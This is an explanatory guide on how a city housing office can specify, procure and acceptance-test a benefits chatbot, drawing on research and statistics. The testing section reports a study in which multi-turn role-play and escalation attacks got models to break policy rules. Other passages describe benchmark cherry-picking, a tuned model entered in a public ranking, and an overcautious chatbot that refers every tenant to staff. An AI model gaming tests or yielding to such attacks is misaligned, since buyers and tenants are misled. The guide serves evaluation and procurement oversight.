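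More elaborate diagrams may not suit an office like this. Rosenberg's master's thesis, *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2025), found that plain-language requirements and goal diagrams made systems easier to understand for people who already knew machine learning.

### What models do when nobody states a requirement

Even if the office writes its list carefully, it will leave things out, and a language model will fill the gaps in its own way. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the result is what people wanted on three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. For each task, they gathered 20 requirements from existing prompts (the written instructions developers give a model), brainstorming and mistakes in models' answers.

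Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, in rotation, so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. A short program or another AI model then checked each answer against all 20. A person who reviewed 1,095 of the AI verdicts agreed with 95.6% of them. The researchers tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which are now old.

In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format (70.7%), such as opening with a summary, and much worse on conditional requirements (22.9%), such as warning about the weather when it might spoil a planned activity. The true figure for conditional requirements is probably lower, because the AI checker counted them as met whenever they did not apply. This weakness should concern the housing office most, because benefit rules are full of conditions.

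Developers were not good at guessing which requirements they needed to state. The models met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts without being told to, and only 14.3% of the requirements in those prompts were conditional.

Model updates also hurt performance more on unstated requirements than on stated ones. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write product descriptions that a reader could skim. A housing office that liked the chatbot's short paragraphs but never asked for them could lose them after an update.

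Stating every requirement in the prompt worked badly. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements conflicted. In 11.4% of pairs, stating one lowered accuracy on the other by more than 5%, as when an explanation had to suit beginners and also describe how the code handles errors. Accuracy on other requirements dropped sharply for no obvious reason. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy on using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

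The researchers saw similar patterns in two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning. Their program for choosing which requirements to state raised Llama's average accuracy by 3.8% with prompts a little over half as long. The prompts were artificial and no working developers took part, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

The buyer's list of requirements and the chatbot's instructions should therefore be separate documents. The housing office needs the full list, including things the chatbot already does well, because the office has to retest all of them after every update. The supplier can decide which requirements the instructions need to include.

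Yang and colleagues also work out how many answers somebody must read to discover a requirement that nobody has thought of:

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − r × v × n)

Here p is the desired chance of finding the requirement, r is the share of questions to which it is relevant, v is how often the system violates it on those questions, and n is the chance that the reader notices a violation. If the requirement is relevant to 20% of questions, the system violates it half the time and the reader always notices, reading 29 answers gives a 95% chance of finding it. If instead 2% of tenants have lodgers, the chatbot gets a fifth of their questions wrong and a reader spots half of those errors, the office would have to read about 1,500 answers for the same chance, so it is far quicker to ask an experienced caseworker which cases go wrong.

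### Long lists of rules on 2026 models

Newer models follow long lists of instructions much better than older ones, at least when the instructions are simple. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) asked models to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. The best model included 68% of the words when given all 500. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) repeated the test with newer models. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, but it published its data and code.

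Other rules are much harder to follow. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on up to 12 rules at a time, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. With seven rules, even GPT-5.5 met all of them less than half the time, and 12 of the models fell below half with three rules or fewer. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread one to three format rules over a conversation. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all the rules in 48.4% of tasks, although a strong model had solved every task at least once in eight tries during the test's development. Tasks with more rules were harder, but the length of the conversation made no detectable difference.

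The tests count different things, so these results are less contradictory than they look. A report with 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks 50 of them, and would fail a test that allowed no omissions. Vasileva also found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, so the chance of following every rule is roughly the product of the chances of following each one. A chatbot that follows each of ten rules 98% of the time will follow all ten in only about 82% of its answers.

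Nobody needs a housing chatbot to avoid the letter "e", so the low scores are weak evidence of how often it would misstate a savings limit. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a project closer to ordinary work, in which models wrote school test questions under a growing list of rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 92.7% to 91% after the team added ten rules, then rose to 93.2% and stopped improving. The new rules had mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 96.7% with the same rules, so a better model helped more than further instructions did.

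Stronger models have since come out and probably do better on all of these tests. It still makes sense for the office to decide which few rules every answer must meet all at once, and to set a separate threshold for each of the others.

### Rewriting "accurate and know its limits"

The office's first draft contains two wishes. The example of the chatbot that refers everybody to the phone line shows that the office also wants the chatbot to answer the questions it can. The office writes one requirement for each of the three wishes. The requirements cover only questions in English or Spanish about eligibility, savings, income or deadlines, so that easy questions about opening hours cannot raise the scores.

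| | 1. Correct answers | 2. Useful answers | 3. Knowing its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Condition** | The benefits pages and what the tenant has said settle the answer, and the chatbot gives one. | The benefits pages and what the tenant has said settle the answer. | The answer depends on a fact the tenant has not given, or on a caseworker's judgement. |
| **Measure** | Share of answers that state every rule correctly and leave out no condition affecting this tenant | Share of questions that the chatbot answers instead of referring the tenant to staff | Share of replies that ask for the missing fact or refer the tenant to staff, without giving a decision |
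| **Threshold** | At least 97%. A chatbot that gives no answers fails. | At least 85% | At least 95% |
| **Severity** | Critical: the tenant may lose benefit. | Moderate: the tenant has to call. | Serious: the tenant may act on a guess. |
| **Who decides disputes** | Ruth Adeyemi, appeals officer | Tomas Lind, manager of the phone line | Ruth Adeyemi, appeals officer |

Each target value needs a reason. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, asks developers to justify their target values by the context and by how critical the task is. Bayizere marks which parts of the project's revised acceptance rule rest on a calculation. The housing office can do the same. It chose 97% because its staff get 6% of answers wrong and it wants to halve that. It chose 85% because the phone line can handle the remaining calls. The office labels the 95%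 as a guess and will reconsider it after the trial.

To see whether the new text works, the office can try it on three imaginary chatbots. Suppose each receives 100 questions, of which the benefits pages settle 80. (A real acceptance test would need more.)

| Chatbot | Correct answers | Useful answers | Knowing its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers everybody to the phone line | None given: fails | 0 of 80: fails | 20 of 20: passes |
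| Answers everything and adds "I may be wrong" | 70 of 80 (88%): fails | 80 of 80: passes | 0 of 20: fails |
| Answers most questions and refers the doubtful ones | 70 of 72 (97%): passes | 72 of 80 (90%): passes | 19 of 20 (95%): passes |

The second and third chatbots give the same number of correct answers, but the second also gives ten wrong ones and guesses at 20 questions it should have declined to answer. A supplier could have argued that the second chatbot met the first draft, since every answer it gives includes a warning that it may be wrong.

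The supplier must meet all three thresholds, but changes that help with one will often hurt another. For example, a more cautious chatbot makes fewer mistakes but refers more tenants to staff. The supplier uses the severity row to decide which requirement takes priority while it makes adjustments.

People will still disagree about some answers. Suppose a tenant writes that her pay went up in March and asks when she has to tell the office. The chatbot replies, "Within 30 days." On the benefits page, the 30 days run from the first payslip at the new rate. The supplier considers the answer correct, but a caseworker considers it incomplete because the tenant will not know when to start counting. Adeyemi works for the city, so the supplier may want somebody independent in her place, and the two sides should settle that before testing starts. If they keep her, she decides that the starting date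 is a condition affecting this tenant and marks the answer as wrong. She then adds her decision to the text of the first requirement so that the caseworkers treat similar answers the same way.

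## Checking a supplier's claims before signing

The housing office has its three requirements, and a second company has now asked to compete with the local firm for the contract. Each company showed the head of the office a chatbot that answered a dozen questions about savings without a mistake, and each says it has tested its product thoroughly. She has to choose between them before the winner builds the version for the acceptance test.

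Both companies know much that she does not, including their own test results, which language model produces the answers, whether the demonstration used a more expensive model than tenants will get, and which subjects they left out of the demonstration because the chatbot handles them badly. They may know little more than she does about the training data, because they rent the model from a developer that keeps most of that information private.

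### Two suppliers who look the same

Suppose one company is careful and the other careless, with these figures:

| | Careful supplier | Careless supplier |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot is worth to the city | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| What it costs the supplier to provide | $160,000 | $70,000 |

If the head of the office could tell the two suppliers apart, she would buy from the careful one at a price between $160,000 and $200,000, and the two sides would share a gain of $40,000. But she can't, and she thinks each company is equally likely to be the careful one. A chatbot chosen blindly is worth $140,000 to the city on average, so she should pay no more than that. At that price or less, the careful supplier would lose at least $20,000, so it withdraws. Once she realises that only the careless supplier would accept her price, she will offer at most $80,000. The city gets the worse chatbot,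 and the shared gain falls to $10,000.

This is adverse selection, and its severity depends on how common careful suppliers are. If a share p of suppliers is careful, a chatbot chosen at random is worth 200p + 80(1 − p) thousand dollars on average. That equals the careful supplier's cost of $160,000 when p is two-thirds. Above that share, careful suppliers can stay in business even though nobody can identify them.

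In this example, a check that reliably distinguished the careful supplier from the careless one would be worth up to $30,000, the difference between the two gains. A supplier's description of its thorough testing can't serve as that check, because the careless supplier can write the same description.

### What suppliers write when cities ask

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, tried to give buyers more information through a standard form, the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open-ended questions for suppliers about subjects such as training data, performance and intended use. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms, and a supplier that wants to join has to fill one in. The coalition mainly checks that the forms are complete and leaves each government to judge the quality of the answers.

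Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the forms on several topics from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantial information). Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 forms getting the top score. The lowest score went to 22 forms on training data and 22 on evaluation.

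Twenty-one of the 39 forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number. Other suppliers gave a number without describing the test behind it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No supplier reported a result on a publicly available set of questions. One reported how much time its product saved on writing reports, which is useful to a buyer but does not show whether the reports were correct.

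The answers about training data often gave just as little detail. One of the better ones, with a score of 2, came from the supplier of a chatbot for residents, which wrote that it had trained the product on "publicly available government webpages". A city reading that would still not know which governments had published the pages or how old they were.

Suppliers gave reasons for saying so little. Many saw the form as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. They also expected anything they wrote to a government to become public under open-records laws, and one warned that it "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Suppliers who built on another company's model often could not answer questions about its training because its developer had not told them.

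A supplier that rents its model has a good reason for not describing the training data, but it can still ask its own chatbot 200 questions, count the mistakes and publish the count without revealing its methods. Suppliers probably leave this figure out because an honest number looks bad in a public registry. If one supplier reports 84% accuracy and another claims "high accuracy" without giving a figure, a buyer who cannot judge either claim may well prefer the second.

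Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms cannot support a technical evaluation, and advise the coalition against certifying quality based on them alone. But they think the forms still help start a useful conversation. One supplier, asked about poor operating conditions, wrote that results "totally depend on the use case". A city can reply by describing its own use and asking how the product performed in a similar one. A privacy specialist at one agency recalled a supplier that answered openly, though imperfectly, because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it.

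That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly people's recollections of their own dealings. All the interviewees came from organisations engaged with the coalition, and suppliers who stay away from it may be less forthcoming. The housing office should still ask both companies to fill in the form, since it costs the city almost nothing, and use any answers they leave blank to plan the next meeting.

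### Cities that knew what to ask

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They found that suppliers often left out basic facts unless asked. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might invent answers, and an employee said that the risk of inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the supplier.

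Some cities knew what to ask, often because they had adopted questions from the FactSheet, but struggled to judge the answers. One employee described asking suppliers for their R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions match what actually happened, and then wondering, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Suppliers measured performance on their own private data, so a city could not compare one company's figure with another's. The housing office can at least tell whether a reported figure is good enough, because it has already set its threshold at 97%. It still has to find out whether the supplier measured it on questions like its own.

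Other suppliers refused to answer. When one told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she cancelled the purchase, because under her city's policy that answer was unacceptable and she had the authority to cancel. Reviewers elsewhere lacked that authority, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards. The housing office should therefore agree before the first meeting who can reject a supplier.

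These cities had acquired most of their AI without a formal tender. Employees signed up for free tools, bought cheap subscriptions on a city purchasing card or reused another government's contract. Those suppliers never see questions that a city asks only in its tender documents. The study over-represented large cities, so smaller cities may have even less help. The researchers also did not interview suppliers, who may have had reasons for some refusals that the employees did not hear.

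Finding questions to ask has become much easier since those interviews. More than 600 public organisations now belong to the GovAI Coalition, and there is an international standard for buying AI. Singapore has begun to accredit firms that test AI systems. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the country has also proposed an international standard (ISO/IEC 42119-8) that would make test results for generative AI easier to compare. But in the forms Kuehnert and colleagues collected up to October 2025, well over a year after the interviews, most suppliers still did not give the numbers a city would need.

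### Evidence from outside the company

The head of the office can also look for evidence written by someone other than the supplier. Its value depends mostly on who paid for it, what the testers had access to and whether their tests included anything like questions about housing benefit.

| Evidence | Who usually pays | What the tester can examine | Does it cover this use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark score | The model's developer or the benchmark's organisers | The language model, usually without the supplier's additions | No |
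| Certificate of management process | The supplier | The company's records, procedures and staff | No |
| Paid auditor | Usually the supplier | Whatever the client agrees to open up | Only if the audit uses this city's rules and questions |
| Tester paired with a deployer | The tester, the deployer or a public subsidy | The working application | Yes, for the organisation that takes part |
| Small paid trial | The buyer | The chatbot, as a tenant would use it | Yes |

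A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare their models. Suppliers can choose which scores to show, which can make a model look noticeably better than it is. Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of questions right in the long run, and its maker tries it on ten equally difficult benchmarks of 100 questions each. Chance typically moves each score by about four points, so the best of the ten will average about 86%, and the maker can truthfully advertise that score. The same thing happens when a developer tries ten versions of a model on one benchmark and publishes the best result.

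Developers can also enter public rankings with a different model from the one they sell. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned to please voters and released a different one. The site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer.

Training can also make benchmark scores misleading. Benchmark questions and answers often end up on the web, where developers gather training data, so a model's training data may include the answers. A developer can also deliberately train a model on very similar questions. Either can raise the score without making the model any better at explaining a savings limit. The head of the office can use benchmarks to rule out a weak or outdated model, but both companies may well be renting the same model,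 in which case the scores cannot distinguish between their systems.

Certificates mostly concern how a company is run. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls over areas such as data security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies use certificates like these as a rough sign of good practice because no comparable schemes exist for how a model behaves or whether it suits a particular use. A company can follow all its procedures and still sell a chatbot that gives the wrong deadline. The security certificate is still worth asking for because tenants will type their earnings and family circumstances into the chatbot.

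An auditor can test the chatbot's answers directly, but the supplier usually hires the auditor, decides what to include and may withhold a bad report. The head of the office should ask for the whole report and check which version of the chatbot it covers and how the auditor accessed it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises testers to use a system the way its end users do, under realistic conditions. Testing only the rented model would not show how the chatbot uses the city's pages.

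The buyer may find it as hard to judge the auditor as the chatbot. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a Singapore government agency, says that no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm exists, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The foundation has responded by accrediting testers, and has announced its first group of accredited firms. Its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes checks on a firm's technical competence, finances and capacity to do the work. Accreditation lasts 12 months.

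The scheme helps a buyer avoid an incompetent tester, but it does not certify any chatbot as safe. The foundation warns that a test covers the system only as it was on the day of testing, and leaves out risks from differences in deployment or from connections to other companies' systems. The housing office would therefore learn little from a good audit of the same chatbot in another city about how it handles this city's income rules.

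### Testing real applications in Singapore

In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be in use or about to be, and the testers had to be independent of whoever built or deployed it. They also had to test the whole application, not only the model inside it.

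AI Verify Foundation reports that the pilot's participants rarely found ready-made benchmarks useful, except for checking whether applications open to the public produced harmful content. Most used test questions written for the particular application. Nobody had the right questions at the start, so people and AI models had to produce them, which took effort. That fits the housing office's position, since its real enquiries are the only thing neither company can supply. However, only five of the 17 applications served people outside the organisation, and 12 had a person involved in the process, so most of the pilot covered easier cases than a chatbot that answers tenants on its own.

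A permanent programme followed the pilot. By May 2026 the effort had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the foundation charges nothing for introductions, but testers may charge for their work, particularly if they have already done one test for free. In 2025 the foundation was working on a partial subsidy for deployers. Testing takes place in the deployer's or tester's computing environment. Participants publish their testing methods and the difficulties they had, but keep the results confidential.

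Confidentiality makes companies more willing to take part, but it limits what other buyers learn. If one of the two suppliers has been through such a programme, the housing office will know that somebody tested the supplier's application, but not how it performed unless the supplier shares the results. The city would gain much more by taking part as the deployer, because it would receive the results. But by then it would probably have chosen its supplier.

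### Paying two suppliers for a small trial

A trial before the main contract gives the city evidence of how the system performs in its own use. *AI's Procurement Challenge* (2023), by NAIAC, a committee that advises the US president on AI, favours having companies demonstrate their products on a realistic problem, and describes contracts that keep several suppliers in competition. *Practical Advice for Acquiring Artificial Intelligence*, published by NCMA, an association of contract managers, suggests competitions in which companies work with the agency's own data. Few results from such trials have been published, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning.

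The housing office could pay each company $5,000 to connect its chatbot to the benefits pages. The office would then ask both chatbots the same 100 real questions, with names removed, without showing them to the companies beforehand. Caseworkers would need about 17 hours to mark all 200 answers at five minutes each. The test should cost well under the $30,000 that a reliable check was worth in the earlier example.

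A hundred questions are enough to show a large difference between two chatbots. If one gets 95 right and the other 75, the gap is very unlikely to be luck. If the scores are 93 and 88, the gap could easily be luck, and the office should choose on other grounds, such as which company answered its questions more openly. The office also has to keep the trial questions out of the acceptance test.

Gisele Waters, who led work on the international standard for buying AI, warned on a podcast from the association of US state procurement officials (NASPO, 2025) that free pilots can be dangerous. A product is hard to remove once it has become part of daily work, and the office may have adopted it without any competition or public discussion. A small paid contract with an end date avoids some of these problems. It may still fall below the price at which city rules require a formal review, so the office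 should ask the IT and legal departments to look at it anyway.

### What IEEE 3119-2025 asks of buyers

The standard that Waters worked on is IEEE 3119-2025, which IEEE (2025), an international engineering association, published in May 2025. It runs to 177 pages and covers commercial AI products and services that an organisation buys under a formal contract. IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* lists its six processes:

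1. Problem Definition
2. Solicitation Preparation
3. Vendor Evaluation
4. Solution Evaluation
5. Contract Negotiation
6. Contract Monitoring

The third process is separate from the fourth, so a buyer has to judge the company and the product separately. This is especially useful to a non-expert because most of the evidence that suppliers like to offer, such as certificates and famous customers, concerns the company. Under Solution Evaluation, the housing office would look at the trial answers, and a company with an excellent record could still fail.

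The standard also comes with more than 26 tools, and IEEE offers training that uses some of them, including lists for tracking risks and scoring guides for comparing suppliers. Cari Miller, who worked on the standard with Waters, told the NASPO podcast that buying AI takes a group from several departments. For the chatbot, the group could be the head of the housing office, a purchasing officer, somebody from IT and a lawyer. Miller also said that buyers often expect the supplier to deal with every risk, when some of the work can only be done by the buyer. If the chatbot costs a tenant a month's benefit, for example, the city has to decide how the tenant gets the money back.

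The standard takes time to use, and IEEE charges for it. It is written for formal contracts, but Johnson and colleagues found that cities got most of their AI in other ways. An office that buys a chatbot on a purchasing card is unlikely to read a 177-page document first, though it could still ask a few of the right questions.

### Questions a non-expert can ask

The questions below need no technical knowledge, and suppliers can answer them without revealing their methods. Several follow advice in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* to check a supplier's record and its plans for updates. The quoted evasive answers come from the forms that Kuehnert and colleagues examined.

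| Question | An evasive answer | A usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which model will answer our tenants? | We use a range of leading models. | The model's name, developer and version, and whether the demonstration used the same one |
| How often is the chatbot wrong? | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | We put 400 tenants' questions from another city to it. It got 31 wrong, 19 of them about income. Here are all 400. |
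| Where does it do badly? | It will "totally depend on the use case". | Lodgers and irregular earnings. We pass those questions to staff, and here are ten it got wrong before we did that. |
| What information does it rely on? | "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet" | Your benefits pages, which we copy every night. We don't know everything the developer trained the model on, but this is what it has published. |
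| Who else has tested it, and who paid them? | We are fully certified. | The tester's name, the date, the version, the fee we paid and the complete report |
| What will change after we sign? | We update it "frequently". | We will give two weeks' notice of a new model and can restore the old one within a day. |
| Which customers use it for something similar? | A page of logos | The names of two benefits offices, and of one customer that stopped using it and why |

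A supplier who admits to not knowing something, as in the answer about training data, gives the buyer more information than one who hides the gap. If an answer is evasive, the head of the office should explain what she needs and ask once more, because the first reply may have come from a salesperson who did not know. If the second answer is also evasive, she should treat the question as unanswered when she compares the two companies.

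She can also check a usable answer without understanding the technology. A company that reports 31 mistakes in 400 questions is claiming that its chatbot is right about 92% of the time. She can pick 20 of those questions at random, type them into the chatbot and ask a caseworker to mark the replies against the other city's rules. If the claim is true, she should expect one or two mistakes, and the chance of six or more is less than one in a hundred.

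## Building the acceptance test and setting the pass mark

Suppose the housing office has now chosen one of the two companies, and the company has built the chatbot for tenants. Before the city pays, the office has to ask the chatbot questions and count its mistakes. The company has promised that at least 97% of answers will be correct. That promise covers every question tenants will ever ask, but the office can test only a few hundred or a few thousand.

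NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a 2026 statistics publication from the US standards agency, calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how often a system is right on the test questions, and generalized accuracy is how often it would be right across the larger population of similar questions. The city is paying for generalized accuracy but can only observe benchmark accuracy. How well one estimates the other depends on which questions the office picks and how many.

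### Ordinary questions and rare ones

Much more guidance is available on using existing tests than on writing new ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, Japan and the EU. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises that a test of a customer-facing application should resemble real use in its wording, style and difficulty. But the guide doesn't explain how to build such a test, and nobody has published a test for this city's benefit rules.

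Most of the test should be a random sample of real enquiries from the past year, with names removed and spelling mistakes left in. A random sample contains each kind of question about as often as people ask it, so the office does not have to estimate the mix. Emails are better than notes of phone calls, because people type differently from how they talk and staff tidy up callers' wording when they take notes.

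A random sample will contain very few rare cases. If 2% of tenants have a lodger, 500 questions will include about ten from such tenants. The office therefore needs a separate set of cases where a mistake would be especially harmful, with its own score and pass mark. Suppose the chatbot gets 490 of 500 ordinary questions right (98%) and 70 of 100 lodger questions (70%). Pooling them gives 93.3%, which is too low, because lodger questions make up a sixth of the test but only 2% of tenants have lodgers. Weighting each score by its share of real use gives 0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 70%, or 97.4%. That looks like a pass, but the chatbot would still get three in ten lodger questions wrong.

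Caseworkers should choose the rare cases by how much harm a mistake would do, not by how hard a case seems to them. NIST analysed the results of 22 language models on a set of difficult science questions and found only a weak relationship between the difficulty the question writers assigned and how difficult the questions were for the models.

The test may also need a separate set of questions for Spanish-speaking tenants. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested AI services on questions about the 2026 US elections, taken word for word from Google's most common autocomplete searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 32% of the Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If one in ten of the housing office's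 enquiries is in Spanish, a gap of that size would lower the overall score by less than two points.

### Rewordings and conversations

Each question in the random sample has one wording and no follow-up. To find out what happens when tenants word a question differently, the office can borrow from CheckList, a method introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020). CheckList is adapted from software testing and has three types of test.

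| Type of test | What the tester does | Example for the housing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Asks simple questions that each need one ability | A tenant with $12,000 in savings asks whether he can claim. The answer should be no. |
| Invariance | Changes something that should not matter | Adding a typing error or changing the tenant's name should not change the decision. |
| Directional expectation | Changes something that should matter | Raising the tenant's savings from $6,000 to $12,000 should turn a yes into a no. |

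The directional test catches a chatbot that tells everybody they do not qualify. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. Software at the time mostly produced labels such as "positive" or "negative", which a program could compare. With a chatbot, a person has to read both answers and decide whether they mean the same thing.

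Tenants also ask follow-up questions, and a chatbot that follows a rule in its first answer may break it in a later one. *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) studied this with the kind of rules that companies write for their own assistants, such as a school's rule that its assistant must not edit students' essays. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 300 such policies for 30 industries, and kept 1,100 prohibitions that a reader could check from the conversation alone. They gave each model the policy in its standing instructions, then tried three ways of getting it to break the rules.

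| Model | One prohibited request | Prohibited request after two to four permitted ones | Planned attack over up to seven turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |

Longer conversations alone made little difference, except for Llama 3.1 8B. The models mostly broke rules when another AI model planned the conversation to make them do so, for instance through role play or gradual escalation. In the last column, unlike the others, a rule counts as broken if any of the attacker's five strategies for it worked. If the five attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, GPT-4o's 25.1% would correspond to about 5.6% per attempt. An AI model judged the answers and agreed only moderately with human reviewers (kappa = 0.51, against 0.73 between the two humans).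 These models are all old now, and current ones probably do better.

Many tenants will press a housing chatbot for an answer, though few will plan an attack on it. A tenant who doesn't know his partner's savings may answer the chatbot's question with "no idea, just tell me yes or no", and ask again when it declines. The chatbot should still give no decision, under the office's third requirement. The office can turn perhaps 50 of its questions into conversations of several messages, some where the tenant presses for an answer and others where he mentions an important fact only in his third message.

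### Keeping the questions from the supplier

A supplier that knows the test questions can tune the chatbot to them. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the US government's budget office (OMB M-25-22), tells federal agencies to evaluate AI systems with data they have defined themselves. The supplier should not have access to that data, which should be as similar as possible to the data the system will handle in use. Suppliers must also give agencies the access and time they need for testing. An agency may let the supplier run the tests instead, but it must then watch closely and, if practicable, demand enough detail to verify or repeat the results.

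The memorandum does not bind cities, but a city can copy the rule into its own contract. Little is known about how well the rule works. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, looked closely at 13 purchases by four federal agencies and found that the agencies were not yet systematically recording what they learned, including about testing requirements. NIST has adopted the same principle for a new programme that scores AI models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

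A held-back test set stays secret only until the office uses it. The chatbot runs on the supplier's computers, so every question the office types in may end up in the supplier's logs. The office should have the supplier commit in writing to one version of the chatbot before the test starts, finish asking the questions within a few days, and never use them again as a secret test. It also needs a spare set in case of a retest. Both sets should come from the same random draw, so that neither is easier.

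### Testing the chatbot that tenants will use

The supplier could offer the office a developer interface, which lets a program send thousands of questions automatically. But tenants will use the page on the city's website, where the standing instructions, safety filters or even the model may differ.

The election test led to a dispute about this. Innovating for the Public Good had collected more than 150,000 answers from seven AI services by late October 2026. According to Gardner, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake. Anthropic's Claude did worst on these questions, with about one answer in three wrong or outdated. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (NPR, *AI chatbots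 are becoming political advisers*, 2026). The nonprofit said its results on the web version were comparable.

If that is right, the developer interface does not explain Claude's result. But the testers had to make the comparison to answer the objection, and a supplier that has just failed an acceptance test has a strong reason to object. Before the test, the housing office should ask 100 practice questions through both the developer interface and the website. If the results differ noticeably, it can run the whole test through the website, which takes longer but removes the grounds for this objection.

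Users' circumstances can also affect the answers they get. States United's *AI and Elections*, which tested AI services on voters' questions, used a free ChatGPT account and Google's AI, both in a private browsing window and on an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. For the housing chatbot, the testers should use ordinary phones as well as office computers, and start a new conversation for each case so that one tenant's details do not influence the next answer.

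### What a perfect score proves

The office considers one mistake worse than all others, which is telling an eligible tenant that she does not qualify. It wants this to happen in less than 1% of the cases in its severe set, which are eligible tenants with lodgers, irregular earnings or other unusual circumstances. Suppose it tests n such cases and the chatbot makes no such mistake. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a result that good is

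(1 − p)ⁿ

The higher p is, the less likely a perfect score becomes. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A perfect score on 100 test cases supports a claim that the system's true failure rate is below about 3%, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every case. To support a claim of "below 1%", the system would need a perfect score on 299 cases.

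The office could therefore require 299 cases without a single failure. This protects tenants well, but it is very hard on the supplier. A chatbot that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance (0.995²⁹⁹) of passing. Even a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 cases would fail the test about a quarter of the time. To be 95% sure of passing, the supplier would need a failure rate of about one in 5,800. Few suppliers could promise that, and those who understood the arithmetic would either decline the contract or charge more to cover the risk.

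### Buyer's risk and supplier's risk

The buyer's risk is the chance that a test passes a bad system, and the supplier's risk is the chance that it fails a good one. To calculate them, the two sides have to agree on what "bad" and "good" mean. Say that a chatbot is bad if it fails in 1% of cases or more, and good if it fails in 0.5% or fewer. The test has n cases and allows up to c failures. To keep both risks at or below 5%, n and c must satisfy two conditions:

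- A chatbot that fails 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of c failures or fewer.
- A chatbot that fails 0.5% of the time has at most a 5% chance of more than c failures.

The smallest test that meets both has 3,137 cases and allows 22 failures. A bad chatbot would fail about 31 of them on average and a good one about 16. Anyone can check these figures with the binomial function in a spreadsheet. The result is less certain for a chatbot between the two rates. One that fails 0.7% of cases, for example, would pass the test about 56% of the time.

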